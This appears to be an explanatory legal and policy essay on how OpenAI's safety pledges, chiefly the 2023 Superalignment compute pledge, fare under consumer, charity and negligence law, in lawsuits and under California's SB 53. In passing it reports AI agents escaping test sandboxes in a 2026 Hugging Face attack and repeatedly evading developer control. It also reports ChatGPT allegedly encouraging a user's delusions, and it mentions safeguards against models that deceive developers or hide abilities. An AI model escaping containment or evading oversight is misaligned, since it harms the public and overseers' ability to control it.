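OpenAI made the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a blog post of 5 July. It announced a new team under Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had four years to find out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". *Compute* is computing power, chiefly time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. OpenAI also wrote that the 20 percent would go to the problem "over the next four years", and that it expected many teams to contribute.

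News reports differed on what the 20 percent was a share of. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* described it as a fifth of "today's secured computing power". The South China Morning Post left out "to date" and wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which readers could take to include future purchases. Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI had secured 1,000 units by July 2023 and would secure another 9,000 by July 2027. The pledge would be 200 units on the first reading and 2,000 on the second. The words "to date" favour 200, which would be only 2 percent of the compute secured by July 2027.

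OpenAI also published no timetable. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team's work, who said that nobody had told the team how to interpret the pledge. It might have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the rest in the fourth. OpenAI had also offered the compute to the problem as well as to the team, so it could arguably count work by other groups toward the pledge.

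The post contained no escape or amendment clause. OpenAI warned that its research priorities would change, but not that it might cut the resources. It also used the post to recruit, urging machine learning experts to switch to alignment. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported. Anyone considering a job on the team would have wanted to know that it would have enough chips, and OpenAI had good reason to reassure them. Under Scanlon's Principle F, those recruits have the strongest case that OpenAI made them a promise.

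### How the team ended

Sutskever left in May 2024, and Leike announced his resignation two days later. OpenAI then told the rest of the team, which had about 25 members, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work.

About half a dozen people told Kahn that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said the team drew on the company's regular budget, which managers reset every quarter, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Leike wrote under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", but he gave no figure. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back shares from former employees who criticised it, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said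 it had never done so and was changing the paperwork.

Their main claim does not quite prove that OpenAI broke the pledge. Ten months into a four-year plan, equal instalments would have come to only about 4 percent of the July 2023 total, so a team that had received far less than 20 percent might still have been on schedule. The refusals and the decision to disband the team are stronger evidence. If OpenAI had meant to supply most of the compute in the fourth year, it would have had little reason to disband the
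 team that would mainly use it during the first year.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, but Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied publicly to Leike. They thanked him and described an approach that emphasized testing models under development over theories about controlling future ones. This suggests a change of plan, but in the passages Kahn quotes they neither withdrew the pledge nor claimed to have kept it. Its formal status is therefore unclear, and the four years it covers do not end until July 2027.

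The 20 percent figure was less useful to outsiders than it seemed, because OpenAI's announcement did not state how much compute the company had. Outsiders could not calculate the amount pledged or tell whether the team was getting it. In the reputation model, the probability of detecting a broken pledge was low until insiders talked to a reporter.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

A contract normally requires each side to give something, and the public gave OpenAI nothing in return for its pledge. Researchers who took jobs because of the pledge may have a stronger case, since American courts sometimes enforce a promise when someone reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. Most other people would have to use the laws against deceiving consumers.

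The main federal law is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a 1983 policy statement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a company's statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who are acting reasonably and is *material*, meaning that it is likely to affect their decisions about a product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. Only the FTC can sue under section 5, but the states have similar laws, many of which also let customers sue. Florida's law requires judges to give weight to how the FTC and the federal courts interpret section 5.

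The FTC has often used section 5 against companies that broke voluntary privacy promises. In 2000 it sued Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, for trying to sell customer data that it had promised never to share. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course Hooked on Phonics. Gateway had rewritten its privacy policy and then rented out information that customers had provided under the old one. The FTC accepted that a company may change its policy for the future, but charged that applying the new terms to the old data was unfair. Both companies settled, so no court tested the argument at trial. If the argument is right, an amendment clause protects a company less against people who have already given it something in reliance on the earlier terms.

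Pledges about future conduct are harder to attack, because a company can break a promise that it sincerely meant to keep. To show deception, a plaintiff usually has to prove that the company never intended to perform, had no reasonable basis for the promise, or kept repeating it after abandoning the plan. Kahn's sources disagreed about the timing of the team's problems, which would matter here. Five said the problems grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors dismissed Altman, who soon returned. Their account would support a defence that OpenAI honestly changed its plans. One said the problems had existed from the beginning, which would suggest that OpenAI never arranged to supply the compute. OpenAI had also written in the present tense that it was dedicating the compute, which a court might read as a claim about what the company was already doing.

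Under these laws, quietly dropping a commitment is riskier than openly withdrawing it. A company that leaves an old assurance in place may mislead each new customer who reads it, until it announces the change. Companies that quietly dropped their 2020 climate targets escaped attention, but an attorney general who later found such a target still in a company's advertising would have evidence against it.

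Companies can also argue that a statement was *puffery*, promotional language too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard investors who claimed that the chief executive had broken the company's published ethics code, reasoning that such a code is a set of aspirations. That was a securities case, but judges reason similarly about advertising. A company that calls safety its priority can easily use this defence. OpenAI would find it harder to call "20%" puffery, though it could argue that without a timetable it had not yet broken the pledge.

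Most private suits over the computing pledge would probably fail because the plaintiffs could not show reliance or injury. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, and one who alleges deception must also show that they relied on the company's statements. Few people can have subscribed to ChatGPT because of the share of computing power OpenAI promised a research team. The state's attorney general does not have to prove reliance or loss, and so could sue over the pledge even if customers could not.

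The California Supreme Court's decision in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) weakened an objection OpenAI might raise, that a research pledge is not advertising. The court held that Nike's statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, even though Nike had made some of them in letters to newspapers and universities. The parties settled before any court decided whether the statements were false.

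### A company's own standards as evidence of care

Someone who sues a company for negligence must show that it owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and harmed them as a result. The company's own rules can be evidence that it took too little care. If it once required a precaution, it evidently knew of the danger and thought the precaution was workable. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), California's Supreme Court allowed a jury to consider a police department's own safety rules when deciding whether an officer had driven carefully.

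When a company breaks its own rule, that is usually evidence of negligence but not proof of it. The company may hold itself to a higher standard than the law does, and if every lapse made it liable, it would have a reason to write weaker rules. A rule can still be useful evidence after it loses its formal status, because withdrawing the rule does not change what the company knew when it wrote it.

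The computing pledge would be poor evidence in most injury cases, because a plaintiff would have to show that more research on superhuman AI would have prevented a particular harm from an existing product. The connection is much closer when a company neglected a precaution on the system that caused the harm. After the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

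### The promises that plaintiffs have used

| Suit | Who sued, and when | Main claims | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | A resident, 2025 | Defective product, failure to warn, negligent design, public nuisance | A halt to OpenAI's products in Hawaii until it adopts safety measures |
| Lines | A ChatGPT user, July 2026 | Defective product, negligence, unfair competition, negligent undertaking | Damages, a refund and changes to ChatGPT |
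| Florida | The attorney general, June 2026 | Deceptive practices, fraudulent misrepresentation, negligence, defective product, public nuisance | Damages, penalties and a ban on the practices |
| California | The attorney general, November 2026 | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Penalties, surrender of profits and a change of practices |

Only the Hawaii plaintiff plainly asks for the computing pledge to be reinstated. Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar who had spent two years trying to get state legislators to regulate AI, described his federal suit in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. He wanted OpenAI to keep its products out of Hawaii until it adopted measures it had endorsed, including committing 20 percent of its resources to alignment and safety research. That is broader than OpenAI's pledge, which was to devote 20 percent of its compute as of July 2023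 to one research problem over four years.

Hunt uses the broken pledge to argue that OpenAI removed safeguards it had once thought essential, and he takes from it the measures he wants the court to order, but none of his four claims treats breaking it as a wrong in itself. He sued because he believed that OpenAI had abandoned the pledge, so his expectation is clearly normative. By his account, OpenAI first replied that regulating AI is a "political question", one that judges should leave to Congress and the president. This defence does not depend on whether the company kept its word. To sue in federal court, Hunt also has to show a concrete injury of his own, which is difficult when most of the dangers he describes threaten everyone in Hawaii.

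Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, attempted suicide in March 2025 after weeks of conversations in which, he alleges, ChatGPT encouraged his religious delusions. Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, dated 1 July 2026, mentions that OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team but does not mention the 20 percent computing pledge. His lawyers cite the team's end and testimony from Elon Musk's suit against the company as signs that OpenAI had put growth before safety. They also quote OpenAI's founding promises to humanity and say these were not "mere marketing slogans", apparently to head off a defence that the promises were puffery.

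For the deception claim, Lines's lawyers rely on statements more directly about the product. They allege that OpenAI advertised safety features that it knew often failed, and they count his subscription fees as the money he lost. They may have trouble proving reliance, because they do not identify a statement that persuaded him to subscribe. He cannot have relied on one of the posts they cite, about OpenAI's ability to detect users in crisis, because OpenAI published it in August 2025, months after he was hurt. That post may still help to show what safeguards were feasible.

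Lines's lawyers also use OpenAI's earlier practice as a measure of how careful it should have been. They allege that the company tested GPT-4 for more than six months but squeezed the testing of GPT-4o, the model Lines used, into a week so that it could launch a day before a Google product. They also accuse Altman personally of *negligent undertaking*. In general, a person who voluntarily takes on work that protects others must do it with reasonable care, even if he had no duty to take it on. The lawyers say Altman breached this duty when he took charge of the safety work before the launch and cut it short. The claim is based on his actions because a promise to protect people is usually not enough on its own.

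Florida's case is mainly about how OpenAI sold ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the founders' 2015 promise to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and says it ended in March 2019, when OpenAI set up a company that could pay investors. But the state uses this mostly as background to a pattern of alleged deceit. Its stronger evidence is OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", and posts assuring parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers. Such a post is easier to prove material than a research pledge, because a parent might well act on it. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) counts ten claims and reports that the state wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

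California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure "sandboxes", environments closed off from the outside world. OpenAI's agents escaped anyway, and the company says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. The state calls the assurances misleading and also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies.

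These assurances make a better basis for a deception case than the computing pledge would. They described what OpenAI was already doing, so the state can compare them with the company's practice, and OpenAI could not defend itself by saying it had honestly changed its plans. The state can also use the internal policies to argue that OpenAI was careless by its own standards. California's law on published safety frameworks offers a more direct way to enforce that kind of document.

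OpenAI told NPR that the suit seemed to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. This may help OpenAI argue that nobody yet knows how to contain such agents, but it does not make the company's own assurances accurate. OpenAI told the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the state's claims.

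After the attack, OpenAI said it was "investing significantly more" to intervene faster when its models misbehave (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without*, 2026). The 2023 pledge had a similar aim, but OpenAI attributed the new investment to the attack. The statements the newspaper quotes give no percentage, which makes the new promise harder to break.

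A company's warnings can serve as evidence too. On 12 November four organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the companies' statements about catastrophic risk, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly". The plaintiffs cite these statements to show that the companies understand the danger. If such suits succeed, companies may become less willing to admit risks, much as Jiang and colleagues feared that firms would stop admitting missed climate targets.

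### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC is also conducting an industry-wide inquiry that covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. An official confirmed it on 30 September 2026, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The FTC can close an inquiry without charging anybody.

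If the FTC did bring a case and won or settled it, the most important result might be the resulting order, because the FTC can fine a company for disobeying an order but generally not for a first violation of section 5. In 2011 Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises and accepted a 20-year order. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle FTC charges that it had violated that order.

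## OpenAI's founding promises in court and before the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a charity, and the law lets some people enforce a charity's promises even if they have no contract with it. Elon Musk, who had given it about $38 million, sued over its shift to profit-making and lost in May 2026 because he had waited too long. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained more without a trial. In October 2025, before OpenAI restructured, they got written conditions that made some of its old assurances enforceable.

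### What OpenAI promised at the start

OpenAI announced itself in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity as a whole. It wrote that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" and that it would share any patents with the world.

In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but warned that it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. OpenAI also made an unusual promise about *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within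 two years. But OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and said it would work out the details case by case.

The charity's legal terms were more modest. *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in Musk's case published by FindLaw, quotes the founding documents. OpenAI's specific purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. It would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit" and could not be organised for private gain. The sentence on open source was qualified by the words "when applicable", and OpenAI later removed that sentence from its certificate of incorporation. Unlike a blog post, a charity's stated purpose legally limits what its directors may do with its assets.

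OpenAI's leaders also gave Musk private assurances. In September 2017, when the founders were discussing how to raise more money, he wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. Sam Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Greg Brockman said he would like to continue with it. On Owens's account, enthusiasm is closer to an intention than to a promise. But Musk had asked for a commitment, and Altman and Brockman were trying to keep his support, which is the situation Scanlon's Principle F describes.

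Brockman was less sure in his private notes. That November he wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a company that pursues both profit and a public benefit.) In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary and moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property there. It capped investors' returns and said that investors and employees had to sign agreements putting the Charter first, even at the expense of their own financial stake.

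### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024. One of his claims was *promissory estoppel*, which allows a court to enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on, even without a contract. Musk withdrew the suit that June without explanation, as Fortune (2025) reported. When he sued again in federal court in August, he used other claims, so the case produced no ruling on promissory estoppel.

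Two of those other claims are also useful for people trying to enforce a pledge. An *implied contract* is an agreement that people show by their conduct rather than state. Each side still has to give something, and Musk said he had given money in return for OpenAI remaining an open nonprofit. A *charitable trust* arises when someone gives property for a specific charitable purpose. The recipient must then use it for that purpose, even though the donor gets nothing in return.

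| Claim against OpenAI | What Musk had to show | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Express contract | An agreement stated in words | The judge dismissed it in May 2025 |
| Implied contract | An agreement shown by conduct | Musk gave it up in October 2025, when he had to choose between it and unjust enrichment |
| False advertising | Harm from relying on a misleading public statement | The judge dismissed it in May 2025 |
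| Fraud | A knowingly false statement on which he reasonably relied | The judge let it proceed in January 2026, but the jury did not decide it |
| Charitable trust | A gift for a specific purpose, which OpenAI abandoned | It went to trial, and the jury found it too late |
| Unjust enrichment | A benefit that OpenAI unfairly kept at his expense | It went to trial, and the jury found it too late |

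The lack of a signed agreement weakened Musk's case from the start. At a hearing in February 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said he had put in "a lot of money" for a deal made "on a handshake", according to Fortune (2025). A month later she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. Courthouse News reports that she found no contract or gift document beyond a series of emails, but rejected OpenAI's claim that there was "no evidence" of specific commitments. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her as writing that it was a "toss-up" whether the emails had created a charitable trust. She offered an early trial on that question because of the public interest.

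OpenAI's public statements helped Musk least. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Gonzalez Rogers (2025) rejected his false advertising claim because, by his own account, he had agreed to fund OpenAI in June 2015, six months before the public announcement, and had helped write the announcement. A donor who first learned of OpenAI from the announcement would not have had this problem. She also found that the promises Musk said had persuaded him to donate were definite enough not to be puffery.

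OpenAI then argued that a donor has no right to enforce a charitable trust. In California, only the attorney general could do so until 1964, when the state's highest court allowed suits by people with a special interest in the trust. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers ruled that donors have such an interest. She cited a leading legal treatise that justifies donor suits partly by society's interest in honouring donors' "reasonable expectations". The law thus protects something close to a normative expectation, but only for people who gave money, not for the millions whom OpenAI promised to benefit.

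OpenAI also argued that Musk had made a general gift, which creates no trust. Musk replied that he had given on the terms that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source. The judge thought the evidence could support either side. She added that a donor's terms can create a trust even if they match what the charity already does, as with a gift to a hospital for medical research.

Brockman's notes mattered most to the fraud claim, because in California it can be fraud to make a promise without intending to keep it. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that a reader could take the notes as evidence that Brockman meant to deceive Musk. But Musk had testified that in 2017 he began to suspect he was being "swindled", and someone who disbelieves a promise cannot easily claim to have relied on it. He had stopped his quarterly donations that year but kept paying OpenAI's rent until 2020. His suspicion did less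 to weaken the charitable trust claim, because a charitable trust does not depend on the donor's continued belief in the recipient.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, starting when he discovered the wrong or should have discovered it. He filed his federal suit on 5 August 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). His trust claim was therefore too late if he should have known of the wrong by August 2021, and his unjust enrichment claim if he should have known by August 2022.

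The evidence of what Musk knew was mixed. Altman had sent him a draft of the subsidiary's terms in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and in September 2020 Musk publicly complained that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and had told him little. Altman had told him that the subsidiary's profits were capped, but there was no evidence that Altman had shared the specifics of the cap or mentioned the transfer of nearly all the charity's assets. In his 2019 message, Altman wrote that investors "should never expect a profit", although the cap allowed them more than $250 billion. Musk said he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion.

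After a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had filed both claims too late. The jury was advisory, so the final decision was the judge's, and she agreed with the jurors the same day, 18 May 2026. "I think there's a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding," she said, according to Michigan Public (2026). The jurors never had to consider whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. They also did not rule on OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself behaved badly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

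Musk asked for $150 billion, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He got none of these. His motives were easy to attack because he now ran a competitor and had proposed in early 2018 that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla, but they did not decide the case.

Time limits on lawsuits favour a company that abandons a promise gradually. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have answered that the nonprofit still controlled everything and that investors' returns were capped. By the time the change was unmistakable, he had probably known enough for years that the time limit was already running. His right to sue could therefore expire while he still expected OpenAI to honour its promise.

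Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reports that the judge suggested he might have difficulty winning. He had no automatic right to appeal immediately because his remaining claims, mainly about competition between AI companies, were still before her. On 19 May he asked her to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language summary of the case up to 10 August, says that she had not yet granted this request and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. She had also sent the whole dispute to mediation. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes an appeal filed by xAI, but in a different case about trade secrets.

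### The attorneys general and the restructuring

A charity exists to benefit the public, but members of the public usually cannot sue it. The state's attorney general acts for them. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had authority over OpenAI because its founders had incorporated the charity there. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also had authority because the charity held its assets and did its work in that state.

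In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its for-profit arm would become a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The new company would take control of OpenAI's business from the nonprofit. The nonprofit would own shares in the company and fund charitable work in fields such as health and education.

OpenAI needed both attorneys general not to object, since either could have asked a court to stop the charity from giving up control. It also had little time, because SoftBank, a Japanese investor, had agreed to invest up to $40 billion but could cut that to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of 2025. In the reputation model, a public official could delay or block G, the gain from dropping the promise.

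In April 2025 more than 30 people, including ten former OpenAI employees, signed *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter to the two attorneys general. They quoted the charity's legal purpose and the Charter, and argued that nonprofit control was a safeguard OpenAI had no right to sell at any price. Dozens of California nonprofits and labour groups also petitioned Bonta, with more emphasis on money. They wanted him to ensure that the charity received full value for its assets and that people independent of the company would manage them.

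Former employees had also asked to file a brief in Musk's case, but Gonzalez Rogers refused because the brief made factual claims and did not help her with the legal questions. An attorney general can consider a letter from anyone, so the former employees did not need to show that OpenAI had injured them personally.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit* reports that Musk's lawyers called the new plan a "cosmetic restructuring". Musk's suit may have influenced the decision, because the judge had let much of it proceed four days earlier. But there is better evidence that the attorneys general influenced it, because they had power over the transaction and OpenAI named them when it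 explained its decision.

Jennings and Bonta continued to press OpenAI after May. In September they wrote to the company about deaths that followed long conversations with chatbots. They reminded it that its charitable mission included safety and that they were still reviewing its plans.

### The conditions of October 2025

The restructuring went ahead on 28 October 2025. Jennings issued a statement that she did not object, subject to conditions, and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC.

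| Earlier assurance | Its position after October 2025 |
|---|---|
| A nonprofit would be in charge | Enforceable. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
| Safety would come before profit | Enforceable, but only on safety and security issues, where directors must consider the mission and not shareholders' financial interests |
| AI should benefit all of humanity | Part of the company's legal purpose, in very general terms |
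| OpenAI would seek to release open-source technology | Not among the conditions |
| Investors' returns would have a limit | Gone. Investors hold ordinary shares, and the foundation received about 26 percent of the company |
| OpenAI would stop competing and assist a safety-conscious rival that was closer to AGI | Not among the conditions |

The conditions on safety are the most specific. A committee of the foundation's board reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models, and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair can attend meetings of the company's board but may not be a member. OpenAI had already set up this committee voluntarily, but the conditions now prevent it from disbanding the committee the way it disbanded the Superalignment team.

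The foundation's control may be weaker in practice, because most of its directors also sit on the company's board and may hesitate to overrule a decision they have just made there. OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two of the foundation's directors did not sit on both boards. In 2026, OpenAI paused training and shelved a model after its agents broke out of their tests, but it is unclear whether the safety committee had any part in those decisions.

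The safety rule is also narrower than what OpenAI said in 2019, that the Charter would come first in everything. On matters other than safety, the company's directors may now balance the mission against profit. For example, someone who wanted OpenAI to give up revenue to publish its research could not rely on the new rule.

Whether the charity gained or lost money from the change depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Under the 2019 structure, it would receive whatever was left after investors reached their caps. If those caps had stayed at $250 billion in total and OpenAI returned $200 billion, the charity would have received none of the leftover profits, whereas a 26 percent stake is worth $52 billion. If OpenAI returned $10 trillion, the charity would have received $9.75 trillion under the old structure and $2.6 trillion under the new one. The caps actually grew as OpenAI raised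 more money, so the old structure was less generous than these figures suggest. The new one also entitles the charity to more shares if the company's value rises enormously. Even so, the cap mattered most if one company captured most of the wealth from AGI, a future the founders had worried about.

The clause on assisting a rival was unlikely to survive as a condition. An attorney general protects charitable assets, so it would be odd for one to require a charity to help a competitor. The rival would also have an obvious reason to enforce the clause, but it would have to persuade a court that OpenAI owed it something. OpenAI is not known to have said that any rival meets the clause's test.

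Bonta also obtained a commitment that OpenAI would remain in California. Nobody had promised that in 2015, but it mattered to a state that collects taxes from the company and its employees. Officials who enforce a promise choose which parts to insist on, and may add aims of their own. The conditions also leave enforcement largely to the two attorneys general, so former employees who think OpenAI has broken the conditions have to persuade one of their offices to act. Bonta's November 2026 suit relied mainly on other laws.

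No official has this kind of power over most safety pledges. Anthropic has never been a charity, so in February 2026 it could drop its pause pledge without asking any attorney general. OpenAI depended on the two offices only while it was seeking to restructure. The offices can still enforce the conditions they wrote, but they would now find it much harder to obtain any promise they left out.

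## California's law that makes companies follow their published safety frameworks

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has required large AI developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The law applies whatever the developer's legal form, whereas Delaware and California could impose conditions on OpenAI because it was a charity that wanted to restructure. Each developer still decides what to promise. If it commits to testing every new model for a certain ability and then skips the test, it breaks the law, although it could lawfully have left that test out of the framework.

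### What the law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. The legislature noted in its opening findings that the major developers had already voluntarily made such frameworks standard practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. The table gives the main terms of *California SB 53* (2025).

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Frontier model | A general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations |
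| Large frontier developer | A company that has trained such a model, or begun to, and had revenue of over $500 million the year before, counting its affiliates |
| Catastrophic risk | A foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control |
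| Framework | The company must publish it, follow it and review it at least once a year |
| Changes | The company must publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days |
| New models | By the time of release, the company must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results |
| Internal use | The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments, normally every three months |
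| Critical safety incidents | The company must report them within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for it |

A framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous models, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators and the security of its model weights. The law does not set these thresholds or require particular safeguards.

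SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer follows its framework. It excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, but has no similar exception for failing to follow the framework. A company that honestly misreads its own policy may therefore be liable for breaking it.

Outsiders would rarely find out that a company had skipped an internal step, so the law protects employees who report it. Staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents can report a suspected violation to the attorney general, and their employer may not retaliate or use a contract to silence them. In the reputation model, this protection raises p, the chance that a breach becomes known.

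The fine is probably a weaker deterrent than the publicity a developer would get if a court found that it had broken its own safety rules. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay for the Midas Project, Gallagher notes that Anthropic's revenue was reportedly nearing $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, $1 million is less than half an hour's revenue.

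Private groups can't sue for the penalty. They can complain to the attorney general or the press, or sue under a different law, as Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs did in their unfair competition suit.

### New York and the European Union

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to Mondaq, also makes developers publish a framework and follow it. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she announced that companies would have 72 hours to report a safety incident and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would oversee them. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those fines are still small for these companies,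 but a dedicated office may notice breaches that a busy attorney general would miss.

The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Unlike California, the EU sets an outside standard for what a framework must contain. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the code defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice" (quoted in METR 2025). A signatory that weakened its framework could therefore break this commitment even if it published the change. The standard is vague, so companies can easily argue that they meet it. But the fines can be much larger than California's, up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta declined to sign the code, but it still has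 to comply with the act.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The company wrote in its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that this was its first launch treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, "activating the associated safeguards". It had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but chose to be cautious.

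OpenAI's older frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, called for safeguards against misalignment for models at this level. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. Gallagher points out that OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the same safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

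Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report. The company said a model needed the extra safeguards only if it had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests and that internal experts agreed. It also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

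The Midas Project answered that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped rankings for completing tasks on its own, so the company could not rule out that the new one was autonomous enough. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. According to Gallagher, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

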